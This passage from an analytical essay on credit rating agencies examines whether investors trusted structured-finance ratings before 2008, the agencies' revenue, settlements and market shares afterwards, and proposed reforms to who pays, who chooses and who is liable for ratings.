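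The average hides some differences between deals. AAA yields predicted downgrades in the largest quarter of deals and, by September 2008, in deals issued in 2005, 2006 and 2007. For deals from 2003 and 2004, higher yields went with fewer downgrades. Adelino sees no clear trend in these results, but the later deals had many more AAA downgrades to predict, at 43% for 2006 against 4% for 2004. For the 2006 deals, an extra tenth of a percentage point of yield went with a 1.8-point higher chance of downgrade. This evidence is fragile, because the same comparison six months earlier showed the opposite relationship.

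Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, followed adjustable-rate subprime and Alt-A securities until August 2013, by which time 37% of those rated AAA had defaulted. They found that yields predicted default even after accounting for the rating, including among AAA securities. Across all ratings, an extra percentage point of yield was associated with a chance of default 3 percentage points higher. The extra five years of results probably explain part of the difference from Adelino, since many AAA securities that looked sound in 2008 failed later. AAA investors therefore seem to have known something about default risk, though they used much less information than investors in the lower tranches.

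Investors also missed a risk that they could have seen in the prospectus. Ghent and colleagues measured a deal's complexity by its number of tranches and loan groups and by the length of its prospectus. The most complex deal had 68 tranches, 10 loan groups and a 391-page prospectus supplement. A one-standard-deviation increase in complexity raised a AAA security's chance of default by 6.2 percentage points, but investors did not demand a higher yield. They also accepted lower yields on larger deals, which defaulted more often.

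Bad loans explain very little of the effect of complexity on AAA defaults. The effect fell only from 6.2 to 6.1 points when Ghent and colleagues controlled for how many of the loans ended in foreclosure. They suggest that complicated payment rules let cash go to the junior tranches while the loans were performing well, leaving less to protect the senior ones. In one case they cite, Carrington Capital Management both collected the loan payments and owned the riskiest tranche. It could release millions of dollars to its own tranche by changing the terms of overdue loans so that they counted as up to date. An investor would have had to study the payment rules closely to foresee this.

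The evidence on complexity is mixed. In their study of large issuers, He and colleagues found higher yields on AAA tranches from deals with more tranches. Their sample covered a broader range of mortgage securities than Ghent and colleagues' sample, and their measure of complexity, the number of tranches, was cruder.

### Yields where inflation was likelier

Investors demanded higher yields on securities whose issuers might have shopped for ratings. Among tranches rated below AAA, He and colleagues found that yield spreads were about 9% higher on those with one rating than on those with three (about 0.14 percentage points on a 1.5-point spread), and about 4% higher on those with two. Spreads were also about 10% higher when the agencies disagreed about a tranche than when they agreed. Together with the higher yields that large issuers had to pay during the boom, this suggests that some investors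 understood which ratings to doubt.

A later paper, *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016), compared these yields with later losses. Below AAA, tranches with one rating lost more than tranches with several, and yields predicted losses only for those with one rating. Investors seem to have done their own research mainly where a missing rating gave them a reason to. This fits Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, in which rational investors pay less for a security that may have a hidden bad rating.

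The result also qualifies Adelino's finding. More than three quarters of the securities in Adelino's sample had several ratings, so the predictive power of yields there may have come disproportionately from the minority that did not. However, the two studies measure different outcomes, as one uses downgrades up to 2008 and the other uses losses.

### How closely prices followed the grade

Investors can look beyond ratings and still give them too much weight. In *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011) compared subprime securities that had similar loans and features but different ratings. Prices still followed the ratings closely, but rating differences were much less useful for predicting default. They conclude that prices were too sensitive to ratings, given how much information the ratings contained.

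Suppose two tranches look identical except that one is rated AA and the other A. If the AA tranche is only slightly less likely to default, investors should pay only slightly more for it. If they pay much more, they are either overestimating the rating's accuracy or paying for some other benefit of the label, such as lower capital requirements, and the prices alone are not enough to determine which. Ashcraft and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, so it should count for less than the larger studies of yields and later performance.

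Research on other structured securities also finds that investors relied on ratings heavily but not exclusively. According to Adelino, a 2005 study by Cuchra found that ratings influenced the yields of European securitisations at issue more than any other factor, but that creditors' legal rights and the way issuers sold the securities also mattered. In 2004, Ammer and Clinton found that downgrades of US asset-backed securities moved prices and that investors had not fully anticipated them. Corporate bond prices, by contrast, usually fell before a downgrade. Investors in asset-backed securities seem to have depended more on the agencies for bad news, perhaps because they had no share price or company accounts in which to spot trouble earlier.

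### Who bought AAA securities

AAA classes made up about 90% of the value of the securities in Adelino's sample, so most of the money was in the part of the market where yields were least informative. Adelino found no systematic record of who held which tranches, but company filings and industry reports identify several large buyers.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, bought up to $424 billion of subprime securities between 2004 and 2006. The government had raised its targets for the affordable loans they had to finance, which gave them a reason to buy that had little to do with the quality of the ratings. About 99% of the securities Fannie Mae bought were rated AAA.

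Banks also set up separate companies that borrowed money for a year or less, by selling asset-backed commercial paper, and used it to buy long-term securities. US banks' companies held about 94% of their assets in AAA securities. European banks' companies held about a fifth of their assets in US RMBS, of which 98% were AAA. In July 2004 US regulators let banks keep such companies off their balance sheets. This cut the capital requirement to zero, according to He and colleagues, although the banks still bore the risk because they guaranteed the borrowing. The market for asset-backed commercial paper doubled to $1.2 trillion in three years.

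These buyers needed AAA securities, and often needed AAA ratings from more than one agency. A study by He and colleagues found that 93% of AAA mortgage securities had two or three AAA ratings, which they attribute to investors who could not buy a tranche without multiple AAA ratings. Capital rules explain only part of the demand. From 2002, US banks needed the same capital for AA mortgage securities as for AAA ones, so those rules gave banks no reason to prefer AAA.

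For smaller investors, not checking could have been sensible. Adelino shows this with a model in which investigating a deal has a fixed cost. Suppose that cost is $20,000 and half of all loan pools are weak. Senior investors in a weak pool lose 10% of their money, but only in a crash, which has a 5% chance of happening. Junior investors in a weak pool lose 30% in half of all possible outcomes. For someone investing $1 million, avoiding weak pools is worth an average of $2,500 in the senior tranche and $75,000 in the junior one, so only the junior investor should investigate. For a senior investor with $20 million, it is worth an average of $50,000, so that investor should investigate too.

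This would explain why AAA yields were informative only in the largest deals, where investors could buy more at once. It does not explain the behavior of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac well, because they bought so much that the cost of research hardly mattered. The calculation also depends on the 5% chance of a crash. An investor who trusted the agencies' house-price forecasts would have put that chance much lower and seen even less reason to check them.

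### What else could produce a higher yield

Investors could demand a higher yield on a security even if they trusted its rating. Each grade covers a range of risks, so yields could differ between stronger and weaker AA securities even if every rating were honest. Investors who accepted an agency's estimate of default risk might also have wanted extra interest on a security that would fail in a general slump. Coval and colleagues compared senior structured securities with corporate bonds and concluded that investors generally did not demand enough compensation for this risk.

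Some securities are also harder to sell. Ghent and colleagues cite a finding that only about a fifth of structured securities without government backing traded in the 21 months from May 2011. If the riskiest tranches were also the hardest to sell, their yields would predict losses even if buyers cared only about being able to sell. Tranches with only one rating could have had higher yields for the same reason. The higher yields on large issuers' securities are better evidence of distrust, because there is no obvious reason those securities would have been harder to sell.

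Even when investors distrusted a rating, they may have demanded too little extra interest. During the boom, they wanted about 0.15 percentage points more a year from large issuers than from small ones, or 0.75% of the investment over five years. Large issuers' securities then fell in price by about 10 percentage points more than small issuers' did. The extra interest would have compensated for that risk only if investors put the chance of such a crash at 7.5% or less. At a 20% chance, the expected extra loss would have been 2% of the investment, more than twice the extra interest.

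Nobody knows what probability investors in 2006 should have assigned to the later losses, so the size of those losses doesn't prove that the extra yield was too low. Large issuers' securities fell further than small issuers' securities that had started with the same yield, which is better evidence. He and colleagues found that controlling for the initial yield reduced the gap only slightly. Investors had noticed a difference between issuers but had priced in only a small part of it.

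### Why the discounts didn't restrain the agencies

Adelino's results suggest that many AAA buyers trusted the ratings, or at least behaved as if they did. The higher AAA yields for large issuers, and the link with default that Ghent and colleagues found, suggest that other buyers understood some of the risk and bought anyway. Bolton and colleagues' model requires a majority of investors to trust the ratings. This is more plausible than it first seemed, because about 90% of the money went into AAA securities and much of it came from institutions with their own reasons to buy them.

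Buyers of the lower tranches were more sceptical than the trusting-investor models assume, but their scepticism did little to make inflated ratings unprofitable. In Adelino's data, A-rated securities paid about 0.48 percentage points more than AAA ones of the same type and expected life. Suppose an issuer obtained a AAA rating for a $100 million tranche that deserved an A, and suspicious investors demanded an extra 0.15 points. The issuer would still save 0.33 points, or $330,000 a year. S&P charged at most $135,000 to rate a whole RMBS deal, so the saving would cover the fee within months. The issuer's gain would disappear only if investors demanded the full 0.48 points, as they did for A-rated securities.

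The agency lost nothing directly when investors asked for more interest. The issuer paid the extra interest, and the agency collected its fee as long as the securities sold.

Discounts may even have made overrated securities more attractive to CDO managers. Ashcraft and colleagues point out that the agencies based a CDO's ratings directly on the ratings of the mortgage securities in it. A manager would therefore get about the same AAA share from any two BBB securities. If one paid an extra 0.3 percentage points of interest because other investors distrusted it, buying $100 million of it would bring in another $300,000 a year. A manager who recognised that the rating was inflated could prefer the security for that reason, since investors in the CDO's AAA tranches would bear much of the added risk.

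## What happened to the agencies after 2008

The agencies had defended themselves by pointing to what they would lose if a failure were exposed, and the downgrades of 2007 and 2008 publicly exposed one. Mathis and colleagues' model predicts that an agency in this position loses its income from complex products and has to win back trust by turning down bad deals. Moody's did lose more than half of its structured-finance income within a year. There is much less evidence that the agencies won back trust by being strict.

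### Revenue and profits

Structured finance was Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, according to research by Cornaggia and colleagues summarised in Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. It brought in 44% of the total in 2006 and has not regained that importance since the crash. The table shows the ratings revenue that Moody's (2026) reported for the last two full years.

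| Type of rating | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 ratings revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | $1,950 million | $2,132 million | 52% |
| Financial institutions | $727 million | $759 million | 18% |
| Public, project and infrastructure | $564 million | $635 million | 15% |
| Structured finance | $518 million | $558 million | 14% |
| Other | $34 million | $35 million | 1% |

The company also sells data, research and software, so structured ratings now supply only 7% of its total revenue.

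Moody's is still very profitable. Its ratings revenue reached a record in 2025, with an adjusted operating margin of 63.6%. The large agencies' operating margins averaged 53% before the crisis, though the two figures may not treat every cost the same way. In the last quarter of 2025, Moody's bought back shares at an average price of $485.55, which values the company at about $86 billion.

S&P recovered too. It and Moody's together earned $6.2 billion from ratings in 2023 and $4.2 billion in the first half of 2024, according to figures in an SEC staff report (2025). The three large agencies together had taken in just over $6 billion in 2007. Consumer prices rose by nearly half between 2007 and 2023, so the recovery took longer after adjusting for inflation.

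Part of the agencies' lost revenue came from a fall in issuance rather than a penalty for bad ratings. *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) reports around 200 commercial mortgage deals a year from 2005 to 2007 and fewer than 50 in 2008. Investors may have stopped buying because they no longer trusted the ratings, because they expected heavy losses on property loans no matter who rated them, or both. Market shares are a better test, because issuers should have moved to other agencies if investors distrusted particular ones.

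### Market shares in structured and corporate ratings

The three large agencies had 98.8% of all outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.2% at the end of 2023, according to the SEC. More than three quarters of the 2023 ratings were on government debt, where the large agencies have hardly any competition. Their share was lower for corporate issuers (86%) and structured securities (67%).

The large agencies' share of structured ratings fell from 91% in 2012, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012), to 67% in 2023. These figures exaggerate the decline because DBRS, an agency owned by Morningstar, had just moved many of its ratings from the government category into the structured one. Excluding DBRS from the 2023 count would give the large agencies 87%, so without the reclassification their share would be between 67% and 87%.

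Outstanding ratings include many from years ago, so the next table gives the share of new US securities, by value, that each agency rated in the first half of 2024. The rows add up to more than 100% because most deals have several ratings. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) is a newer firm whose published rating history starts in 2011. Collateralised loan obligations (CLOs) are CDOs backed by loans to companies.

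| New securities | Fitch | S&P | Moody's | KBRA | DBRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential mortgage | 63% | 15% | 13% | 42% | 46% |
| Commercial mortgage | 62% | 23% | 52% | 48% | 22% |
| Other asset-backed | 49% | 55% | 52% | 20% | 13% |
| CLOs | 41% | 54% | 48% | 1% | 0% |

In home-loan securities, where the ratings failed most visibly, S&P now rates about one dollar in seven and Moody's one in eight. KBRA ranked first in mortgage securities for all of 2025 (Bancroft, 2026, *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS*), and Fitch led in the second quarter of 2026 (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS and ABS Ratings in 2Q26*).

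S&P and Moody's may have lost business as a lasting punishment for the crisis, or because they became stricter and issuers went elsewhere. Moody's rated 34% of new home-loan securities in 2022 and 7% in 2023. A drop that sudden, 15 years after the crisis, probably had little to do with how people remembered it.

S&P and Moody's are still the two leading raters of CLOs, which have the same tranched structure as the CDOs that failed. Issuers and investors seem to have judged the agencies product by product, so the models' assumption that one scandal ends all of an agency's income was far from true.

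### What S&P and Moody's paid

In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its RMBS and CDO ratings. Half was a federal penalty and the states shared the rest. Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication for insurers, reported that the settlement exceeded a year's profit for S&P, which also paid $125 million to California's public pension fund. The Justice Department had first demanded $5 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *S&P to pay $1.37 billion to settle charges over crisis-era ratings* (2015). In 2017 Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million to the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia, including a federal penalty of $437.5 million.

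These payments total about $2.4 billion. A rough estimate of the three agencies' profit from structured ratings between 2002 and 2007 is $6 billion. This assumes that their combined revenue rose steadily from $3 billion in 2002 to $6 billion in 2007, that structured finance grew from 36% to 49% of revenue at all three, as it did at S&P, and that its profit margin was the industry average of 53%.

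On this rough estimate, the settlements equaled about two fifths of the $6 billion profit. That profit includes Fitch's, so the share for S&P and Moody's alone would be somewhat larger. But because the payments came long after the fees, they were worth only about $1.5 billion in 2006 when discounted at 5% a year, or a quarter of the profit.

Strict ratings would also have earned some of those fees, so the penalty should be compared with only the extra income from leniency. The settlements cancelled the gain if leniency accounted for less than about a quarter of the profit, but inflating ratings was still profitable if it accounted for half. An agency deciding in 2005 would also have allowed for the chance that it would never have to pay. The penalty is small for Moody's current owners, at about 1% of the firm's value in late 2025.

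### What the agencies admitted

S&P's parent company said the settlement contained no findings that it had broken the law. But S&P agreed to a statement of facts that bears on why it had delayed a better mortgage model, which Raiter's testimony left open. S&P's executives admitted that decisions about testing and introducing updates to its CDO model depended at least partly on how an update would affect business with issuers. The Justice Department adds that relevant staff knew in 2007 that many loans in the deals they were rating were delinquent and that losses were probable, but that S&P kept issuing and confirming favourable ratings.

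Moody's acknowledged that in 2004 it began rating some Aaa CDO securities by a more lenient standard than its published one. It extended the practice to all Aaa CDO securities in 2005 and to all Aaa structured securities in 2006. Many arrangers and issuers knew, according to the Justice Department, but Moody's never announced it to the market. Issuers therefore had reason to think Moody's was lenient while investors still thought it was strict, which is almost exactly the double reputation in Frenkel's model.

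The statement also describes the tool that Moody's used for RMBS from 2001. Moody's told investors that its ratings primarily addressed expected loss, but the tool did not calculate expected loss for tranches below Aaa. It was designed to reproduce an older model's ratings. In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that a first check showed the ratings were "4 notches off". Copying past ratings looks more like neglect than a favour to issuers, so the Moody's admissions support both explanations, but for different products.

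### S&P's return to commercial mortgage ratings

S&P's next scandal came a few years after the crisis, in the market for "conduit fusion" securities, which pool large and small loans on commercial property. Ratings of these securities depend partly on the debt service coverage ratio, which compares a property's income with the payments due on its loan. In December 2010 S&P changed how it calculated the ratio. For several months its reports to investors showed the ratio calculated the old way, while its ratings relied on the new one. After investors asked questions in July 2011, S&P found the inconsistency and withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was nearly complete. The deal collapsed, and issuers stopped hiring S&P to rate such securities for more than a year.

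Baghai and Becker treat this as a procedural mistake, but the SEC (2015) charged S&P with fraud, in its first enforcement actions against a major ratings firm. S&P paid more than $58 million to the SEC and $19 million to New York and Massachusetts, and agreed not to rate conduit fusion deals for a year. The charges also covered a misleading article that S&P published when it tried to re-enter the market in 2012, which claimed that its new standards could withstand losses like those of the Great Depression. From October 2012 to June 2014, S&P also monitored existing RMBS ratings with a less cautious assumption than its published criteria called for. S&P reported this monitoring failure to the SEC itself.

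The fine for the 2011 ratings was large compared with the gain. S&P gave up $6.2 million in proceeds and paid a $35 million penalty and $0.8 million in interest, according to NYU Law's *Standard & Poor's Ratings Services*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases. With those sums at stake, an agency would lose money on average by misleading investors if it expected at least a 15% chance of exposure. That is a stronger deterrent than the crisis settlements, but it depends on someone noticing the deception. Investors noticed this one within months because the reports contained a number they could question.

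To see how S&P regained business, Baghai and Becker compared its ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same tranches. Before the shutout there was no gap. Afterwards S&P's ratings were 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher on average, as they would be if S&P rated 10% to 30% of tranches one notch higher than its rivals did and the rest the same. The gap was wider for large deals and for issuers that brought many deals. S&P's ratings did not shift for other kinds of commercial mortgage securities, where it had not been shut out. In the published version of the study, Baghai and Becker report that S&P recovered part of its lost business over the same period.

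Ratings shopping could explain some of this gap. After the collapsed deal, issuers may have wanted a more favorable rating before risking S&P again. Its published ratings would then look generous even if its average opinion hadn't changed. But S&P rewrote its criteria in 2012, and some investors complained at the time that it was weakening its standards, so shopping is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

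The episode is evidence against the recovery that Mathis and colleagues' model predicts. S&P needed to win back issuers as well as investors, partly because it had pulled a rating at a late stage, and it became more lenient rather than stricter. By 2023 it was rating about half of new US conduit deals by value.

### Newcomers with no record to protect

After 2008, new agencies in the structured-finance market gave higher ratings than the incumbents, according to Baghai and Becker's summary of Flynn and Ghent's *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*. The new agencies should have had the most to gain from strictness, because the established ones had just discredited themselves and a newcomer had to prove that it was different.

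This fits Hunt's argument that an agency has no reputation to lose in a market it has just entered. It also resembles Becker and Milbourn's results on Fitch's growth, although in that case the incumbents' ratings rose. A newcomer has to persuade issuers to hire it before investors can learn anything about its ratings, and it can do that more quickly by rating generously.

Higher ratings are not necessarily inflated. The incumbents may have become too cautious after the crisis, and issuers may have hired newcomers mainly for the tranches that the newcomers happened to rate more generously. Only later losses can show which agency was right. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a new agency first builds a reputation for strictness and then exploits it.

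### Corporate ratings and the trust of lenders

The crisis might also have changed how the agencies rated ordinary companies, and how far lenders trusted those ratings. deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, compared three periods: 2004 to June 2007, the two crisis years that followed, and July 2009 to 2013. One test ranked companies by rating to see how many of those that later defaulted were near the bottom. Other tests measured false alarms and missed defaults, how often the agencies reversed their own decisions, and how early they downgraded companies that later defaulted.

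Corporate ratings ranked companies more accurately during and after the crisis than before it, and almost all the other measures improved or stayed the same. The failures in structured finance therefore don't seem to have come from a general decline in the agencies' work.

Lenders nevertheless relied on corporate ratings less. After the crisis, the interest rates on company loans followed the borrower's rating less closely. Loan contracts were also less likely to include a clause that changes the interest rate when the rating changes. deHaan argues that distrust of the agencies' mortgage ratings had spread to their corporate ones, and gives three further results in support:

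- Lenders relied less on S&P and Moody's, which had attracted most of the blame, but their use of Fitch's ratings fell by a smaller amount.
- They began to use ratings more again in the later part of the period.
- They did not reduce their use of accounting data, so they had not simply lost faith in public information.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang had argued in an earlier study that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which exposed agencies to more liability, made corporate ratings too cautious to be useful. Using a broader set of tests, deHaan finds no such decline in quality. The crisis may also have made ratings less useful to lenders by changing their attitude to risk, a possibility deHaan concedes is difficult to rule out.

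This is the closest evidence since 2008 to the cycle that Mathis and colleagues describe. Trust fell after a public failure, stayed low although the ratings were accurate, and then slowly returned. But the model also depends on the agency losing money when it loses trust, and here it mostly didn't. Companies need ratings to satisfy regulations and investment mandates, and have few alternatives, so they kept paying for ratings that their lenders valued less.

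Corporate ratings improved after 2008, but it is unclear whether concern for reputation was the cause. deHaan points to regulatory pressure and public criticism as likely reasons. Two earlier studies found a similar improvement from 2002, after Congress and the press attacked the agencies for failing to predict Enron's collapse.

### Private ratings for insurers

Much recent concern is about private ratings, which an agency gives only to the issuer or to chosen investors, usually for a loan that an insurer or fund has made outside the public markets. US insurers use these ratings to work out how much capital they must hold. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) explains that contracts restrict who may see them.

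Private ratings therefore lack the public scrutiny that Tillman offered as a defence of issuer-pays, but they keep their regulatory value.

Small and medium-sized agencies issue over 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state regulators set common standards. The SEC reports that KBRA and a smaller firm, Egan-Jones, issue most of them. At the end of 2023, Egan-Jones had 20 analysts and about 14,200 outstanding ratings. That is roughly 710 ratings per analyst, more than five times KBRA's figure of about 130. The ratio overstates the workload because one analysis can cover many bonds from the same company.

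SEC examiners found that one small agency, which they did not name, had a performance measurement system that rewarded analysts for producing ratings quickly, regardless of quality. The agency dropped the system, but the examiners continued to find weaknesses in its controls.

The most direct measurement of ratings inflation in this market comes from the NAIC, whose own office also assesses some of the securities that insurers hold. It studied private ratings, which covered about $350 billion of insurers' investments at the end of 2023, and found that smaller agencies' grades were notably higher on average than its office's. KBRA has called the research statistically unsound. The gap could be smaller across all private ratings, because the study could compare only securities that both sides had assessed, and insurers have most reason to buy a private rating when they expect the office to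 be harsh. The gap also does not show whether the agencies were too generous or the office too strict.

KBRA says that it rates private and public debt in the same way and that only the distribution differs. In a study of its ratings from 2011 to 2025, KBRA (2026) reports that more than 99.3% of the securities it first rated AAA still had that grade a year later. This is weak evidence of accuracy because it measures whether KBRA changed its ratings, not whether borrowers repaid. S&P could point to an equally reassuring record of upgrades and downgrades in 2007.

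The NAIC has since created a procedure for replacing ratings it finds unreasonable with its own assessments. In late 2024 it warned that the existing rules could amount to "blind reliance" on the agencies, because it accepted any agency registered with the SEC and the law forbids the SEC from judging the quality of ratings. In April 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that opacity in private credit "can be an issue", according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Monitoring 'Emerging Pressures' in Private Credit Space* (2026). These statements warn of how the system could fail but don't add to the evidence that private ratings are too high.

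The large agencies also earn fees from private credit, which supplied about a fifth of the 2025 growth in what Moody's earns when borrowers issue new debt.

### Debt for data centres

Companies building data centres for AI have become another source of fees. In the last quarter of 2025, Moody's earned 97% more from rating investment-grade corporate debt than a year earlier, which it attributed partly to several large AI-related deals. Its income from public, project and infrastructure debt rose by 30%, and infrastructure borrowing set a fourth-quarter record.

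These figures show how much the agencies now gain from such borrowing, but not whether they are rating it too highly. Debt labelled investment-grade did not necessarily receive top ratings. Most of it is also too new for us to judge the ratings by how often it defaults.

The most important risk would be that many debts fail together, which the agencies misjudged in CDOs. This could happen if many data centres depend on the same few customers or the same forecasts of demand for computing. But much of this income comes from corporate ratings, which held up well through the last crisis.

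## Attempts to change who pays, who chooses and who is liable

Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate most of their debt. Since 2008 regulators and legislators have tried to end free previews of ratings, have someone other than the issuer choose the agency, reduce the legal importance of ratings and make agencies easier to sue. They abandoned or weakened some of these measures and applied others to markets that had almost disappeared.

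### Charging for the review

In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with Moody's, S&P and Fitch on how they rated mortgage securities. According to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008), agencies had reviewed loan pools and discussed their structure with investment banks without charge, and usually earned a fee only if the bank then hired them. This gave them an even stronger reason to please the bank than they had under the two-fee arrangement Coffee described to Congress, because an agency that lost the deal usually earned nothing.

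The agencies agreed to charge for reviewing a deal even if the issuer did not then hire them to rate it. They also agreed to publish information about every deal they reviewed, so that investors could see when an issuer had approached an agency and then dropped it.

The new review fees could remove the reward for leniency only if they made up most of what the agency earned. Suppose an agency charges $30,000 for a review and $90,000 for the published rating. If a strict opinion loses the deal, the agency still gives up $90,000. If it charges $120,000 for the review and nothing for the rating, it earns the same whatever it finds, although it may still want to please the bank to get its next deal.

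Disclosing which agencies had rated a deal might have done more, because issuers in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model stop shopping for ratings once investors know this. But an issuer could still have asked agencies informally what rating to expect, or used their published models to guess it.

The agreement ran for 42 months and covered only non-prime RMBS, according to American Banker's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*. By June 2008 issuers had almost stopped selling these securities, so the agreement never got a proper test.

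### Taking the choice away from issuers

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet proposed a more thorough change called "platform-pays". An issuer would apply to a central platform, such as an exchange or clearing house, and pay it in advance. The platform would choose the agency and pay it the same fee whatever the rating, even if the security never sold. In their model this removes the agency's reason to lie, but it doesn't address how to make the agency do the analysis. A platform that earned more when more securities sold would also have a reason to prefer lenient agencies.

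*Reforming the Rating Agencies*, a briefing paper from the think tank Demos, argued for a similar clearing house that would assign agencies at random and give more work to those with the best records. The clearing house would pay agencies even if they decided a security was too complicated to rate. Before the crisis, an S&P analyst had complained to a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows" and S&P would still rate it.

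The US Senate passed a version of this idea in May 2010, in an amendment associated with Senator Al Franken that would have added section 15E(w) to the Securities Exchange Act. As Jeon and Lovo describe it, an issuer of a structured security would have applied to a board set up by the SEC, which would have chosen the agency for the initial rating. The issuer would still have paid, and it could have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice, so some ratings shopping could have continued.

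Having a board assign rating work might have helped new agencies to be strict, because they could have built a record without first pleasing issuers. The newcomers that rated generously after 2008 may have done so to win issuers over.

The board would still have had to judge which agencies were accurate. The legal scholar Bush favours random selection in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* and describes two proposed tests, one based on how often an agency's rated securities default and the other on the yields of securities with the same rating. The board would learn little from defaults on senior tranches until a downturn. Yields would respond sooner, but before the crisis they were a poor guide to which AAA securities would fail. The tests would therefore work worst for senior tranches, which made up most of the market.

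Opponents also argued that guaranteed work would weaken competition and innovation, that the board would be expensive, and that it might favour the three large agencies. *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), a report by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, found slightly more letters to the SEC against changing the payment model than in favour of section 15E(w). Some opponents said that a new system would only replace one set of conflicts of interest with another.

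### How the assignment board disappeared

Congress left section 15E(w) out of the final Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In section 939F, it instead required the SEC to study an assignment system and then create one by rule. The SEC had to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one. But it had to act only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", according to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*.

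The study was due in July 2012 and came out that December. According to the law firm Orrick, the study considered three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on unsolicited ratings, and other ways of paying agencies. It recommended discussing them at a roundtable. The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* (2013) the following May, with a panel on each option. By 2022, according to Bush, the SEC had not introduced any new payment or assignment system.

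Congress had removed the mandatory system and, in section 939F, left the SEC to decide whether one was needed. That wording weakens Bush's charge that the SEC ignored what Congress wanted. Some designers of alternative models had already told the GAO that they saw little point in developing them further, since regulators and legislators seemed unlikely to adopt them.

### Giving rival agencies the same information

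The SEC did adopt a measure that left the issuer choosing and paying the agency. Since June 2010, its Rule 17g-5 has required an agency hired to rate a structured security to list the deal on a website. According to the SEC, other registered agencies get free access to the site. The arranger must also promise to give them the same information it gives the hired agency, so they can publish unsolicited ratings.

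An outside rating could expose an inflated rating years before any default, which would raise the chance of detection in Elamin's model. An agency might issue an outside rating to improve its reputation, as in Fulghieri and colleagues' model.

The rule provides no payment for the work, however. If analysing a deal costs $40,000, an agency that rates 50 deals a year without being hired spends $2 million and earns no fees. The agency may also put off issuers it hopes will hire it later. Access to information therefore seems unlikely to produce many critical ratings unless someone pays for them. The SEC was asking whether the system worked when it held a panel on unsolicited ratings at the 2013 roundtable.

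### Rotation and second ratings in Europe

The European Union tried to weaken the relationship between agencies and regular clients with a 2013 regulation that limits an agency's contract with an issuer to four years. The agency therefore has less future business to gain by being lenient. The limit addresses the problem in Frenkel's model, where regular clients learn which agencies are lenient.

The rotation rule applies only to re-securitisations, structured securities backed by other structured securities, such as CDOs made from mortgage tranches. That market never recovered from the crisis, and the EU banned most new re-securitisations in 2017, so the rule has almost nothing to regulate.

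Bush would extend rotation to other structured securities and suggests that it could make an assignment board unnecessary. That seems doubtful, because the issuer still chooses the next agency. An agency known for leniency could lose one client after four years and gain another from a rival.

The same 2013 regulation requires an issuer that wants a rating for a structured security to hire at least two agencies. The effect on ratings shopping depends on how investors use the two ratings. If three honest agencies make independent errors with standard deviation σ and the issuer publishes the two highest estimates, their average is too high by 0.42σ, half the bias when the issuer publishes only the highest. The lower of the two is the middle estimate of the three, which is correct on average, so investors who went by it would avoid the bias. With four agencies to choose from, even the lower published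 estimate would be too high by about 0.30σ.

Most structured securities already had a second rating before the crisis. A second rating helps much less if the agencies adjust their ratings in response to each other or to the issuer, as they seem to have done with CDOs.

### Having investors pay

The best evidence that who pays affects ratings comes from the early 1970s, when Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) describes a study of this period by Jiang, Stanford and Xie, which found that Moody's ratings were systematically higher than S&P's from 1971 to June 1974. S&P then began charging issuers too, and over the next three years its ratings essentially matched Moody's.

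Because Moody's charged issuers throughout, comparing its ratings with S&P's helps to separate the effect of S&P's switch to charging issuers from changes in the economy. The comparison doesn't establish which ratings were more accurate, because S&P might have become more generous to please issuers or learned more about them once they were clients.

Investor-paid agencies may also react faster to bad news. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite a 2012 study by Cornaggia and Cornaggia, which found that Moody's was slower to reflect bad news in its ratings than Rapid Ratings, a small agency funded by subscribers. Moody's inflated its ratings mainly for bonds near the bottom of investment grade, where a slightly lower rating would have kept regulated investors from buying them. The regulatory value of a rating explains that pattern more easily than a general slowness to react does.

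The main objection to the investor-pays model is still that investors can learn ratings without paying for them. Even if an agency stopped its subscribers from sharing ratings, others could infer them from the prices at which those subscribers traded. In the earlier example, 100 investors split the $1 million cost of a rating. If 20 of them learned it for free, the other 80 would each pay $12,500 instead of $10,000. Some of them might then stop buying it, which would raise the price again. Eventually the agency might have too few customers to produce the rating.

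Investor-paid agencies also tend to know less about the issuer. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010) reports that investor-paid agencies work from public data, without the confidential information and regular interviews that issuers give the agencies they hire. This is a serious disadvantage in rating structured securities, because much of their risk depends on the details of the underlying loans.

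Investors also have their own interests in how a bond is rated. A fund that already owns the bond doesn't want the agency to downgrade it, while one that plans to buy might welcome a downgrade that lowers the price. An insurer may just want a high rating so that it can hold less capital. According to Demos, large investors in the old investor-pays system used their influence over the agencies to delay downgrades or get early warning of them.

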